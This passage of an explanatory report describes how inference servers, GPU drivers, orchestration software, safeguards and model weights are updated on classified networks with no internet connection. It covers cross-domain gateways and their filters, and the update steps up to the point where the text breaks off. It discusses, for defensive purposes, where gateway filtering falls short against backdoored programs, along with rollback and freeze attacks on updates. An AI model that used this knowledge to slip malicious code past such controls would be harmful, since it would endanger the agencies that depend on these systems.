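# Patching inference software and updating AI models on classified and disconnected networks

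## What has to be updated in a network with no internet connection?

Governments keep some of their most sensitive computing on networks with no connection to the public internet, and some of those networks now run frontier AI models, the most capable models that companies offer. Running a trained model is called inference, and the programs that do it are called inference software. The makers of this software find security flaws and publish fixes, and model developers release better models every few months. An office computer can download these updates automatically, but on a disconnected network someone has to bring each one in from outside and get permission to install it. Most of the public record of how this works is American, and it describes commercial systems much better than classified ones.

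### One request, from the top of the stack to the bottom

Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance asks a model to summarise a week of field reports. Her workstation is on SIPRNet, the US Defense Department's network for Secret information, which carries her request to the data centre that holds the model. That data centre is an enclave, a separately controlled segment of a network with its own security rules. This one has no path to the internet. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, runs such an enclave for Secret work and connects customers to it over dedicated lines.

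Exactly what runs inside any particular enclave is not public, but the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) is a fair guide. It is the Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA) rulebook for companies that host military data. DISA expects the infrastructure of a Secret cloud to be "an exact or close copy" of the same company's commercial one. The layers below therefore come from commercial systems, chiefly a test set-up described in *AI Inferencing in Air-Gapped Environments* (2026). Its author, a Microsoft employee who writes as damocelj, installed a model in a cloud cluster with all outbound traffic blocked.

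The request first reaches the orchestration code, which starts the containers in which the model runs (packages that hold a program and everything it needs), places them on machines, connects them and restarts the ones that fail. Kubernetes is the usual choice. In NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Partner Software*, a list of products that fit the chipmaker's reference design for government customers, six of the seven infrastructure products are Kubernetes platforms or manage them. Orchestration code changes because people find flaws in it and because other layers come to depend on newer versions. For example, Microsoft's managed service for GPUs, the accelerator chips that do the model's arithmetic, requires Kubernetes 1.34.0 or later on isolated clusters.

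Safeguards also need updating when somebody finds a way round them or the customer's rules change. Some are classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise forbidden requests or answers. Others are written instructions the service puts before the user's text, or settings that determine what it blocks and logs. Damocelj's set-up has no safeguards, but NVIDIA includes Fiddler, a supplier of monitoring and guardrails that supports installations on the customer's own premises for Secret data. Little is public about which safeguards accompany a given model into a classified network.

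The inference server, such as vLLM or NVIDIA's Triton, loads the model onto the GPUs, passes requests to it and returns the text. It changes often because a new model design usually needs new code. Its flaws are worth fixing quickly because any user can send it input. The container runtime beneath it creates the container, gives it access to the GPU and otherwise isolates it from the rest of the machine. The runtime's urgent fixes tend to concern that isolation.

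The GPU driver is the privileged software through which the operating system controls the accelerator chips. Manufacturers update it to support new chips, improve speed and fix security holes. Firmware, the layer below the driver, is code stored on the chips and circuit boards. It starts the hardware before any operating system loads. Firmware changes less often than the driver, and updating it generally requires taking the machine out of service for a while.

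The last item is the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The model produces every word of the analyst's summary by doing arithmetic with them. Damocelj used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with about eight billion weights at one byte each, or roughly 8 gigabytes. At the same precision, a model with a trillion weights would take up a terabyte. Weights change because the developer has trained a better model, and the new set usually replaces the entire old set.

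### Patches, settings and new weights

These layers change in three ways. The first is a software patch, which replaces code in the orchestration layer, the inference server, the runtime, the driver or the firmware. It should leave the model's answers more or less unchanged. Before accepting a patch, an administrator mainly needs to know that the file is genuine, the flaw is gone and the service still runs.

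Changing a setting or safeguard may involve only a few lines of text and leaves the model's weights and the code the same. Users can still notice the change within minutes, because the service now refuses a question it answered yesterday, or answers one it refused. This category overlaps slightly with model replacement, because a classifier has its own weights and replacing one resembles a small model replacement.

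Replacing the main model's weights changes all of its behavior at once, including its skills, its typical mistakes and what it refuses to do. Tests of the old version are then weak evidence about the new one, so someone has to evaluate the new version afresh. The three kinds of change can also depend on one another. New weights may need a newer inference server, which may need a newer GPU driver. An enclave that has fallen behind on patches may therefore be unable to run the new model, even if its owners have approved it.

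An ordinary cloud service makes all three changes behind a fixed address. The operator starts containers with the new version beside the old ones, moves traffic to them and shuts the old ones down. The machines download what they need during the update. In a standard Microsoft cluster, they pull container images, the stored packages from which containers start, from registries on the internet. Those images typically include the inference server but not the weights, which the container downloads when it starts. This keeps images small and lets one image serve many models. Users see the same page before and after, and may never learn of the change unless the operator announces it.

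In an enclave, a container that tries to download its weights fails at the first step because it has no internet connection. Damocelj found that engineers had to pack the weights into the image beforehand or copy them to a file store that the cluster could reach. Even a leftover NVIDIA access key in the deployment file would cause an outbound request, which would fail. He describes setting up GPU machines under these conditions as complex and time-consuming, mostly because of the drivers.

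The isolation that blocks downloads also keeps out the people who would normally make the change. DISA requires a Secret cloud to be a closed, self-contained environment, including its management plane, the control systems operators use to run it. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, cleared US citizens operate the company's own Secret cloud. An engineer at the model's developer who could quickly fix a commercial service can't reach the enclave from the public internet. Who does the work instead, and who must approve it, depends on the layer being updated.

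Some updates can still be automated without an internet connection. On its commercial isolated clusters, Microsoft offers a preview feature that installs the GPU drivers and keeps them current. It can do this because it also runs the cloud around the cluster. It is unclear whether customers of its Secret cloud have the same option.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, it directs agencies to ensure that nobody, commercial or otherwise, can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. The silent updates that commercial users accept every week would violate that rule even on a connected network. Read literally, the rule covers security patches as well as new models, but the White House summary is short, and the memorandum itself may treat the two differently.

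### Which side is which, and what "air-gapped" means

Administrators call the network an update comes from the "low side" and the more highly classified network it goes to the "high side". The terms are relative, so SIPRNet is the high side when a patch arrives from an unclassified network and the low side when the same patch moves on to a Top Secret one. Most vendors publish their fixes on the internet, so an update for the most secret networks may have to cross more than one boundary.

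The Defense Department grades clouds by the sensitivity of the data they may hold and the harm that losing it would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines four of these grades, called impact levels.

| Impact level | What the cloud may hold | Usual connection for military users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other unclassified information without special controls | The internet |
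| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits |

A Level 6 cloud is thus cut off from the internet but not from every network. Microsoft describes such a cloud as connected only to SIPRNet, and its own has three regions more than 500 miles apart. Many people would call that air-gapped, but others would not, and the term has caused enough confusion that it needs to be used carefully.

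Strictly, an air gap means that two systems have no physical connection and that data passes between them only by hand. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) reproduces this definition from a discussion in the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the firms that issue website certificates set common rules. One proposal was to add "or wirelessly", since the original covered only physical connections. The US government's national security glossary, reproduced in NIST's *logical perimeter* entry, instead places the air gap at the point where a suitable authority reviews what leaves a system, so its definition depends on a reliable human check much more than on wiring.

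Vendors use "air-gapped" more loosely. The cluster that damocelj calls air-gapped still receives container images through a registry that keeps copies of public ones. *Importing Updates into an Air-Gapped Network*, from the security company Everfox, explains how to bring Windows patches into an "air-gapped" system through the company's cross-domain solution, an approved gateway that moves data between networks of different classification and checks it on the way. On the strict definition, a network with an automated gateway has no air gap. Everfox sells the gateway, so its page is evidence of how people use the term, not of how well the product works.

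DISA runs paired "software factories", shared sets of tools for building and testing code, one at Level 5 and one at Level 6. Moving software up to Level 6 often meant burning CDs and walking them across. Mohseni (2025) reports in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* that the agency then won approval to use an AWS gateway instead. The Level 6 side still has no internet connection, but files can now reach it faster, and people presumably send more of them.

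Classified clouds already had gateways of this sort in 2020. According to *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020), an AWS paper now kept only as a historical reference, the company's Diode service controlled data flowing into its classified regions, and commercial firms could use it to supply the government with data or services. Some enclaves, particularly small or deployed ones, do depend on couriers, but the large clouds that host frontier models have had better options for years.

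### The models now on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the War Department, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which joined a few hours after the other seven. DISA's guide has no Level 7, because it leaves work above Secret to other policies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Some of the eight were still settling contract details that day, and the department didn't say when their products would be available, so the announcement is evidence of permission and intent more than of deployment.

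Anthropic was missing from the list, although its Claude models were already running on classified networks inside Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir. The department had broken with Anthropic earlier in the year over the company's limits on use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The break in effect forced a very large replacement of model weights. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, put the transition at about 90 percent complete. He said Maven had switched months earlier and its users had since seen newer versions of ChatGPT as well as xAI's Grok. Michael was defending the decision when he gave this account.

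Users on unclassified networks do not always get a model first. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the department did not add ChatGPT to its list of tools for unclassified work until 31 August 2026, after months of security testing. If Michael's account is right, some Maven users on classified networks probably had it sooner. Getting a model approved can evidently take longer than getting it across a network boundary.

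Michael signed so many companies because he thought depending on a single model had been a mistake, since the lead in the industry changes from month to month. That is a sensible argument about supply, but using more suppliers adds to the maintenance work. The eight companies include model developers, cloud operators and a chipmaker, so their products cover every layer that the analyst's request passed through, and each company issues fixes and new versions on its own schedule. The department also wants new models quickly, with a target of 30 days. Each release raises the questions of how to get it into the enclave and what happens there until it arrives.

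## What does a cross-domain solution check?

An update reaches an enclave either on media that someone carries in or through a cross-domain solution (CDS), which sits between two networks as a firewall does. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), describes a firewall as closing doors that are normally open, and a CDS as a system that "opens doors that are normally closed". A CDS lets nothing through unless a rule allows it, so most of its machinery checks whether a file fits the rule.

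### A file on its way up

As an example, an administrator on the low side wants to send an archive containing a patched inference server and a Word document of release notes to the high side. The detailed designs of American gateways are not public, so the steps here follow an introduction from the Australian Signals Directorate (2019), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, together with the agency's current rules. Real products arrange the steps in different ways.

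The CDS first checks that the administrator has permission to use it, and then it ends her network connection. It takes the file out of the packets, discards the packets and starts a new transmission towards the high side. Engineers call this a protocol break. It stops a packet that an attacker has crafted to crash the receiving machine, which an ordinary gateway would pass along intact. The new transmission may use a simpler protocol than the old one. For example, the file may arrive over TCP and continue over UDP, which, unlike TCP, doesn't have the receiver confirm what it gets.

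A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in one direction only. Many diodes consist of a light transmitter on one side and a light sensor on the other, with no fibre leading back. Because the receiving side cannot send confirmation, its software has to detect missing data without help from the sender. A diode does not inspect the contents of files and will pass malware, so it is not a cross-domain solution on its own. Some designs put content filters between two diodes.

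The filters then check what type of file the administrator has sent. They compare each file's extension with its header (the opening bytes that identify its real type), then check the rest of the file against the published specification for that type. The organisation keeps a list of the types it accepts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) also requires the filters to unpack archives and decrypt encrypted files so that they can check the contents. Unpacking is limited in processor time, memory and disk space, because an attacker can build a small archive that expands until it overwhelms the filter. The filters block any file they can't inspect.

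The CDS then scans both files for malware with several antivirus engines, since one may detect what another misses. The inference server is an executable, a file that runs as a program, so the CDS also runs it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and monitors it for suspicious behaviour such as unexpected network traffic or changes to system settings.

The CDS may also convert the release notes from Word to PDF, strip out their macros (small programs inside the document), or take the file apart and rebuild a clean copy from the parts that fit the specification. Where such changes are possible, the Australian Signals Directorate considers them more effective than scanning. A scanner has to recognise an attack, but rebuilding the file can destroy a hidden attack that nobody has yet recognised.

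At the release step, a rule or a person decides whether the files may continue. The CDS should confirm that each file went through every filter, for instance by checking a signature that the coordinating software added during filtering. Suspicious files stay in quarantine until a person reviews them. Human reviewers are bad at spotting hidden content without technical help, and they get worse as files become longer or more frequent.

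Finally, the CDS writes a log entry. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026), the entry should record who authorised the transfer, what moved, its source and destination, and when, why and how it moved. For Secret and Top Secret systems, someone must verify the full logs at least monthly. If any part of the chain fails, the CDS should normally block all traffic, including security patches, until the chain works again.

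### Screens and discs

The device just described is a transfer solution. Another kind, the access solution, lets one person use networks of different classification from a single desk. Keystrokes and mouse movements go down to the less sensitive network and a picture of its screen comes back up, but no files cross. An administrator at a Secret workstation could use one to read a vendor's security advisory, but not to copy the patch into her own network. Adam reports that more access solutions are in use than any other kind, so we can't assume that an agency with a CDS can use it to import software.

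Sources differ on whether to treat hand-carried media as a form of CDS. *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022), a talk by an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, counts "sneakernet", the practice of walking files from one machine to another, as one way a transfer solution can operate. The Australian Signals Directorate treats it separately. It reasons that a disc makes only a temporary connection, which exposes less to attack than a permanent link does, but that the process around the disc often lacks the content filtering, detailed audit and origin checks that a CDS provides. Malware that can jump an air gap also travels on such media. The agency lists routine maintenance and patching among the times when an isolated network is at risk.

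Australia's current rules require staff who import files by hand to scan them for malicious and active content, quarantine any that fail and log the transfer. These checks are lighter than those for a gateway and depend on staff following the procedure every time, whereas files cannot bypass the filters in a well-designed CDS.

Agencies still move a lot of data manually. SecurityBrief UK describes a survey for Everfox which suggests that public bodies' modernisation programmes can stall when moving sensitive data depends on manual steps. Everfox sells an alternative to manual transfers, so the survey is weak evidence of how large the problem is.

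### Who writes the rules

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the security requirements for CDSs on classified networks through the office described in its *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The office also oversees the testing programme, studies threats to the devices and advises agencies that want one. Its requirements, called Raise the Bar, cover how makers design and build a CDS, how laboratories assess it and how agencies install and use it. They apply to exported products as well as to those that protect American classified information.

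In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded the two older directives that the office's authority was based on. The memorandum requires the NSA's director to set CDS requirements through an interagency committee and to test products for approval. It doesn't name the office, but these duties match the office's so closely that the office presumably still does the work. The committee has until roughly early December 2026 to rescind or harmonise its older policies, so details that predate the memorandum may change.

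According to Adam, the NSA revises Raise the Bar every year, and a CDS may connect to the Defense Department's classified networks only if it is on the NSA's list of approved products, called the baseline. Some Top Secret and special-access networks may follow a different approval process. A product gets onto the list by passing a laboratory assessment. *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision*, Owl Cyber Defense's announcement about its own device, describes months of testing that included attempts to break in.

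After a product is listed, testers also examine the device where it will operate, officials assess the risk of that particular connection, and the device needs a new accreditation each year. Agencies can often buy a listed product and give it new rules, but if it doesn't support the format of the data they want to move, it may need to be modified, and a certified laboratory then has to test the change. Building a CDS from scratch takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars.

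Partly for these reasons, American officials push agencies to replace their own point-to-point devices with shared services run by DISA and some cloud companies. DISA's connection guide includes a process for agencies that want an exemption. Sharing should make security and maintenance cheaper, but it also means that an AI team with an unusual file to import will probably have to persuade a gateway operator with many other customers to allow it.

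Outsiders can't read Raise the Bar because the NSA keeps it on Intelink, a set of government networks. The Australian documents are useful because they publicly state which checks a gateway must make. They require separate upward and downward paths with independent filters on each, and they call for high-assurance testing of the diodes that guard Secret and Top Secret networks. The American requirements are probably not much looser, but outsiders can't confirm that from the public text.

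Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now considers the whole path that data takes between networks, rather than a single device. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) is for organisations whose attackers can find or buy unknown flaws and chain them together. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* summarises the approach as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones. The NCSC lists AI-enabled discovery of weaknesses among the threats behind the change. This threat matters for the filters themselves because they are complicated programs that constantly open hostile files.

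The British shift is unfinished. According to *Cyber security* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, six new design principles replace the old ones for new systems, but practical guidance and template designs were still to come in May. The NSA approach of checking whether a product is on a list gives agencies a clear answer, but the British approach of judging whether the whole path deserves trust seems better suited to software updates, because much of what makes an update trustworthy happens before it reaches any gateway.

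### What a filter can establish

How much assurance a CDS can provide depends on what passes through it. The easiest case is a message in a fixed format, such as a report of a ship's position. The rules can specify exactly which fields it has, how long each one is and which values make sense, which leaves very little room for anything unexpected. For example, the CDS can reject a latitude above 90 degrees. A classification field also lets it check that the destination may hold the message.

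Documents are less strictly structured, but they can be altered and still keep most of their meaning. A reader of the release notes needs the words and perhaps the pictures, but not the original bytes, so the CDS can discard a great deal that it doesn't understand. The method has limits even here, because there are practically endless ways to hide data inside valid data. The Australian Signals Directorate concludes that a CDS handling complex files can reduce a hidden channel but may not eliminate it.

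By contrast, nearly every byte of a program may affect what it does, so the CDS can't convert it into something simpler and still deliver a working program. Rebuilding it would also break the publisher's digital signature, which the gateway is supposed to validate under the Australian rules. Those rules generally call for content conversion, but according to Australian Signals Directorate guidance, some file types gain nothing from it.

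Inspection mostly shows that a program is well formed. A copy of the inference server with a back door has the same kind of header, sections and libraries as a clean copy. Antivirus engines largely look for known malicious code or patterns. The sandbox tests behaviour, but only for a limited time in a test environment, and a malicious program can wait for a date or network name that never appears there. No general procedure can work out from a program's code everything it will do. A valid signature shows who published the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher's own code is safe.

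Large binary files can be blocked because of their size, even if nothing is wrong with them. A container image for an inference server can run to many gigabytes and hold thousands of files in layers, all of which the filters have to unpack. If unpacking exceeds the limits on memory or disk space, the Australian rule is to stop the check, and a file that the filters can't inspect doesn't go through. A CDS is also supposed to raise an alert or block traffic when volumes exceed set thresholds, and a terabyte of model weights would trigger this unless the operators had planned for it. Format checks also can't find hidden behaviour in model weights, which are mostly long tables of numbers.

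Filtering incoming software is still useful because the checks stop known malware, disguised file types and malformed files that exploit the program opening them. They also force an attacker to put the harmful part inside a genuine-looking program, which usually means compromising the supplier or the build process. The gateway can do little to stop an attacker who manages that.

### The Citadel authorization

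DISA's pair of software factories, called Citadel, is still the best public example of software crossing an American boundary through a gateway. AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, reported from a panel of DISA engineers that the agency started the work around 2020 to modernise command-and-control software. Much of that software ran on SIPRNet, which had no department-wide software factory at the time.

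The Amazon gateway that replaced hand-carried CDs has been open to customers of DISA's software development service since June 2025, when Mohseni announced its approval. He describes the service as suitable for both small teams and large programmes.

He calls the new process faster but gives no figure. He also doesn't specify which file types the gateway accepts, what filters it applies, the largest file it can carry, whether a person approves each transfer, or what conditions came with the approval. The direction of transfer is unclear too, because "between" could cover traffic both ways. The factory exists to produce software, so the gateway presumably carries programs and perhaps container images, but the announcement refers only to data and doesn't mention AI models.

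The approval is weak evidence that the gateway can recognise harmful code. DISA may rely mainly on tests and scans in the Level 5 factory before anything crosses, which would be sensible given the limits of filters. The approval also doesn't automatically extend to other enclaves. Australia's guidance warns that accepting the risk of one CDS doesn't mean the risk of another is acceptable, and the American practice of assessing each connection follows a similar principle.

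### Why so little comes back

A file moving from low to high mainly endangers the enclave's integrity, because it may contain code that alters systems or stops them working, while a file moving from high to low may expose secrets. An attacker can combine the two by sending up malware that sends documents down through the return path. A gateway with only an upward diode prevents the malware from sending documents out through it, which is a strong reason to build import paths without a return path.

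The rules are stricter for exports than for imports. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's controls, a person or service authorised by the chief information security officer must review and digitally sign data before it leaves a Secret or Top Secret system. If staff then export the data manually, they must check the signature and search all the text for sensitive keywords. Manual imports need a scan and a log entry, but no such authorisation.

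Crash reports are among the worst candidates for this process. A crash report from an inference server can include a copy of the program's memory, including users' questions, the model's answers and possibly part of the weights. Most of it is binary, so a keyword search misses a lot, and no reviewer can read gigabytes of it and certify that nothing classified remains. Ordinary logs are easier to review, but they can also reveal user names, file names and what analysts were working on.

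There seems to be no public count of how often American enclaves send diagnostics to vendors, but under rules like these it is probably rare. Some logs do leave classified networks. *The silent workhorse of cross domain assurance*, in which the British supplier Nexor describes its own product, lists exporting security logs among the product's uses. Filters handle logs in a fixed format well, and such logs probably go to a government monitoring centre more often than to the software's vendor.

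A CDS also limits what suppliers learn about failures. The Australian Signals Directorate says it should give low-side users no security-related feedback when a transfer fails, since an attacker could use the explanation to improve the next attempt. As a result, an honest supplier can't find out why its patch failed a filter unless someone with clearance investigates and is allowed to describe the fault. On the commercial internet, a company learns within hours that a release is crashing and can pull it. When the release runs in an enclave, the company's engineers may have to reproduce the fault on their own machines from a short unclassified description, and they may never hear whether the fix worked.

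## How are inference servers, GPU drivers and orchestration code patched offline?

Operators patch an enclave by finding, carrying and installing each fix by hand. The most complete public accounts are product manuals, especially those for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a version of Google's cloud that runs on the customer's premises with no connection to Google. Operators of classified enclaves probably follow similar steps, but they haven't published timings, so the causes of delay given here are partly inferred.

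### From the advisory to the gateway

When a security advisory and a corrected version of vLLM are published, someone on the low side has to notice the advisory and realise that it matters to the enclave. An advisory about vLLM itself is easy to spot, but an inference server also contains many smaller third-party libraries, and an advisory may name one that nobody on the team recognises. This is probably the most common reason that patching starts slowly.

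The team then compares the affected versions with an inventory of what the enclave runs. A software bill of materials, which lists every component in a release, makes this much easier, and the update package described in Google's *Update and patch device* includes one with its own signature. Staff can make the comparison on the low side, but a list of the exact versions that a secret system runs would help an attacker and may be classified. They can also carry a database of known vulnerabilities up to the high side and run a scanner there. If the last import was two months ago, a clean scan rules out only the flaws known at that time. The import can also go wrong. Google's first hotfix for version 1.16.2 of its product had to make the workflow for importing vulnerability reports wait until the import was complete. The most likely cause of delay at this step is an inventory that doesn't match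 the machines, perhaps because someone made an urgent change by hand and never recorded it.

Next the team collects the fix and everything it depends on. If a library is missing, the installation stops and the team has to arrange another transfer. Vendors reduce this risk by bundling a whole release, but assembling the bundle adds to the patch lag, the time from a fix becoming public to its installation in the enclave. Google (2025) released version 1.14.9 on 17 October with a Linux image numbered 20250917. If that number is a date, the image was already 30 days old. By the same measure, the image was 43 days old in Google's November 2025 release, 47 days old in its January 2026 release and 71 days old in version 1.15.3, released on 19 March (Google, 2026). A customer who installed version 1.15.3 the day it came out would still have lacked any Linux fix published since early January, unless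 a hotfix had supplied it.

Staff normally scan the package on the low side first, because a gateway may reject a file without reporting the reason. They then send it through a CDS or carry it across. Large packages and queues for a shared gateway are the obvious causes of delay. The first 1.16.2 hotfix also added a mode that makes hotfixes much smaller by downloading only what has changed since the base release. This only works if the enclave already has that exact base release, so it helps an up-to-date enclave more than one that has fallen behind.

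In Google's manual for its portable appliance, the administrator checks the publisher's signature twice, first after downloading the package and again after copying it from a USB drive to a machine in the enclave. The second check catches changes made in transit, provided the administrator obtained Google's public key separately, because someone who can replace files on the drive can also replace a key stored with them. For the larger product, Google lists a SHA256 or MD5 checksum among the things a customer needs. A checksum detects accidental damage, but it can't be used to verify who made the file unless it arrives by a trusted route. MD5 is also a poor choice against an attacker, because researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 checksum.

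### Import, testing and rollout

Inside the enclave, administrators load the package into a local registry, which replaces the public ones. Google's *Artifact Registry overview* lists container images, operating system images, firmware, virtual machine templates and Helm charts (installation recipes for Kubernetes) among the registry's contents. The typical problem is a missing or misnamed image. Kubernetes then shows the status "ImagePullBackOff", which means that it failed to fetch an image and will retry after a delay. According to Google (2026), this happened to the product's GPU controller during upgrades to version 1.16.1.

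The team tests the new version on the same type of GPU that the enclave uses. Developers compile and tune GPU code for particular generations of chip, so a server that runs well on one may fail or run slowly on another. In damocelj's test set-up, the machine that prepared the model files had the same type of GPU, NVIDIA's A100, as the isolated cluster. A shortage of spare GPUs causes delays, since most owners would rather use an expensive GPU than keep it idle for tests. The big cloud companies have an advantage because their Secret clouds closely resemble their commercial ones, so they can do much of the testing on commercial machines.

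Administrators roll out an update to a small part of the system first and watch it before continuing. Google's appliance runs preliminary checks, loads the registry, and then upgrades the management cluster, the services, the operating systems, the network switch and the storage in that order, waiting for each step to finish. On the larger system, Google lets administrators upgrade one zone at a time.

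Any wait at this point is usually for the maintenance window, when users have agreed to tolerate disruption. Google's *Overview of Upgrade API* describes two windows for each customer organisation, one for patches and one for minor version upgrades. An administrator can override the window, and a separate option skips the checks before and after the upgrade. An urgent flaw is a good reason to override the window, but skipping the checks is much harder to justify when the supplier can't log in to repair a failed upgrade.

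Rollback depends on having kept the old images, settings and data usable. Returning to an old container usually takes minutes, but an upgrade that changes the disks or firmware is harder to reverse. For example, Google found that some machines lost their disk-encryption keys and couldn't start after an upgrade involving version 1.15.3. The second hotfix for that version fixed the problem, but a disconnected customer would have had to bring it in by the same slow route as the release. Firmware can be harder still to roll back, because some devices block the installation of older versions. Google didn't support downgrading two kinds of firmware on one class of GPU server until the first 1.16.2 hotfix.

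### Containers, drivers and clusters

The inference server is the easiest layer to replace. Once the new image is in the local registry, administrators can send the new container a few test requests and then switch to it, much as they would in an ordinary cloud service. They keep the old image in the registry. If the weights are packed into the image, the team may have to transfer them again with each small code fix, so storing them separately makes patching much faster. The team also has to copy the image's signature, because some signing tools store it in the registry as a separate object that a simple copy of the image leaves behind.

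A GPU driver is harder to replace because part of it runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and must match the kernel's exact version. NVIDIA's GPU Operator software installs drivers across a Kubernetes cluster. By default, it fetches container images from the internet, and its driver container downloads operating system packages that match the running kernel. Offline, administrators copy the images into a local registry and the packages into a local mirror. A sample configuration lists about ten images. AMD's *Air-gapped Installation Guide* describes a similar process for AMD's accelerators, and NVIDIA's *Proxy & Air-Gapped Environments* calls for another package mirror for the company's network driver.

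NVIDIA also offers precompiled drivers, which need no package mirror. Each is built for a particular kernel, so a routine Linux patch can leave the GPUs without a working driver until the matching one arrives. Administrators should be careful about copying examples from NVIDIA's manual, because its sample settings for a CentOS mirror turn off package signature checks. This may be tolerable in a demonstration but is a bad default for files that several people have handled.

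An administrator can't replace the driver while programs are using the GPU. She first tells Kubernetes to send no new work to the host, then lets current requests finish and moves or stops the remaining containers. She then installs the driver, restarts the machine if necessary, tests it and returns it to service. If a copy of a model uses all eight GPUs in a server, that copy is offline during the update. An enclave with two such servers loses half its capacity, so administrators have a strong incentive to wait until demand is low, such as on a quiet weekend. Some GPU firmware comes with the driver and loads when the driver starts, but other firmware is stored on the board and needs its own update. In servers that link many GPUs together, the program that manages the links may also have to match the driver's version exactly.

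The main difficulty in patching the orchestrator is that versions must be installed in order. In instructions for an older, related product, Google says that a customer can't upgrade directly from version 1.5.2 to 1.7.0 but must install some version of 1.6 first. Kubeadm, Kubernetes' own installation tool, doesn't support skipping a minor version either. An enclave three minor versions behind therefore has to import, install and check three releases to get the fix it needs. Each upgrade may also remove features that older configuration files still use.

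A newer release can include older components. Google warns that upgrading from version 1.14.12 to 1.15.3 can install an older operating system unless the administrator first loads every available hotfix. Presumably the older product line had received Linux patches that the base release of the newer line lacked. Google also says the hotfixes for 1.16.1 aren't cumulative. The third doesn't contain the fixes from the first two, so a courier needs to bring the earlier hotfixes as well as the latest one.

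### How one driver fix becomes four changes

NVIDIA's drivers normally run programs built for older versions of CUDA, the company's software for general-purpose computing on its GPUs, so most driver fixes don't require a new inference server. A chain of dependent updates becomes necessary when an enclave is so far behind that no fix exists for its driver series.

An enclave might run an old driver series with a matching CUDA version and an inference server built for both. If NVIDIA fixes a serious flaw only in newer driver series, and the enclave's supplier supports those only with a newer CUDA version, keeping the old CUDA version would mean running an untested combination without support. The CUDA libraries are in the inference server's image, along with a machine learning library compiled against them. The supplier would therefore need to rebuild the image, and the new machine learning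 library may require a newer release of the inference server. Fixing the driver flaw would then require a new driver, new CUDA libraries, a new server build and a retest of the model.

The retest is necessary even though the weights haven't changed. A new CUDA version may add up the same numbers in a different order, and because computers round at each step, the totals can differ slightly. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer. The testers should compare the old and new builds on a fixed set of questions to find out whether the answers have become worse, though they don't need to be identical. They should also confirm that the safeguards still block what they should, and measure speed and memory use.

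The team should update one host at a time, installing the new driver before the new server, because the old server can usually run on the new driver. If they installed the server first, its new CUDA libraries might fail to start on the old driver. To roll back, the team reverts the server first and then the driver. They should transfer all the pieces together before emptying the first host, since a missing library would leave it idle until the next delivery.

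### How The Update Framework protects an update

An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so Google's appliance manual has the administrator confirm the version number after unpacking the update. The Update Framework (TUF) is designed to automate such checks. Its development began in 2009 and built on earlier work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers.

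The Update Framework's *Security* defines a rollback attack as one in which the attacker supplies files older than those the client has already seen. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying files the client has already seen, so the client never learns that newer ones exist. A dishonest courier, or someone who controls the download server, could carry out either attack with genuine files and without a stolen key.

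The Update Framework divides the work of signing among four roles, each with its own key or keys:

| Role | What it signs | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that clients should trust for every role | A stolen key that nobody can replace |
| Targets | The size and hash (digital fingerprint) of each update file | A forged or altered file |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | A mixture of lists that never belonged together |
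| Timestamp | The hash and version of the current snapshot | An old but validly signed snapshot |

The publisher keeps the root keys offline and can require several people to sign with them. The timestamp key stays on a connected server, which periodically signs a fresh statement automatically. An attacker who steals only that key can't make clients install a malicious file, because clients use the targets keys to verify files.

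A client starts with a copy of the root file that it received by a trusted route. It accepts the next version only if that version has enough signatures from both the old keys and the new keys. If the first version requires two signatures and the second requires three, the second needs at least two from the old set and three from the new. The client repeats this until it has the latest root file, so an enclave that has missed several key changes needs every root file in between as well as the newest. The client then checks the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list in turn. It downloads the update, stopping if the file exceeds the stated size, and compares the file's hash with the signed one.

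Version numbers on the signed lists stop rollback attacks, because the client records the highest versions it has accepted and rejects lower ones. Administrators can still return to an older program if the publisher signs a new list, with a higher number, that names the older file. If they rebuild a server from a clean image and lose its records, however, the client may accept an old release as new.

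Amazon's TUF client library, tough, carries that risk. According to Docs.rs' *tough 0.22.0*, the library stores its records in a temporary directory and then deletes them unless the developer specifies a permanent directory. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Tough package* also lists a 2025 flaw in which tough saved a new timestamp before it finished checking for a rollback. Because the client can have flaws of its own, the program that verifies the patches belongs in the inventory too.

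### Expired metadata in an enclave

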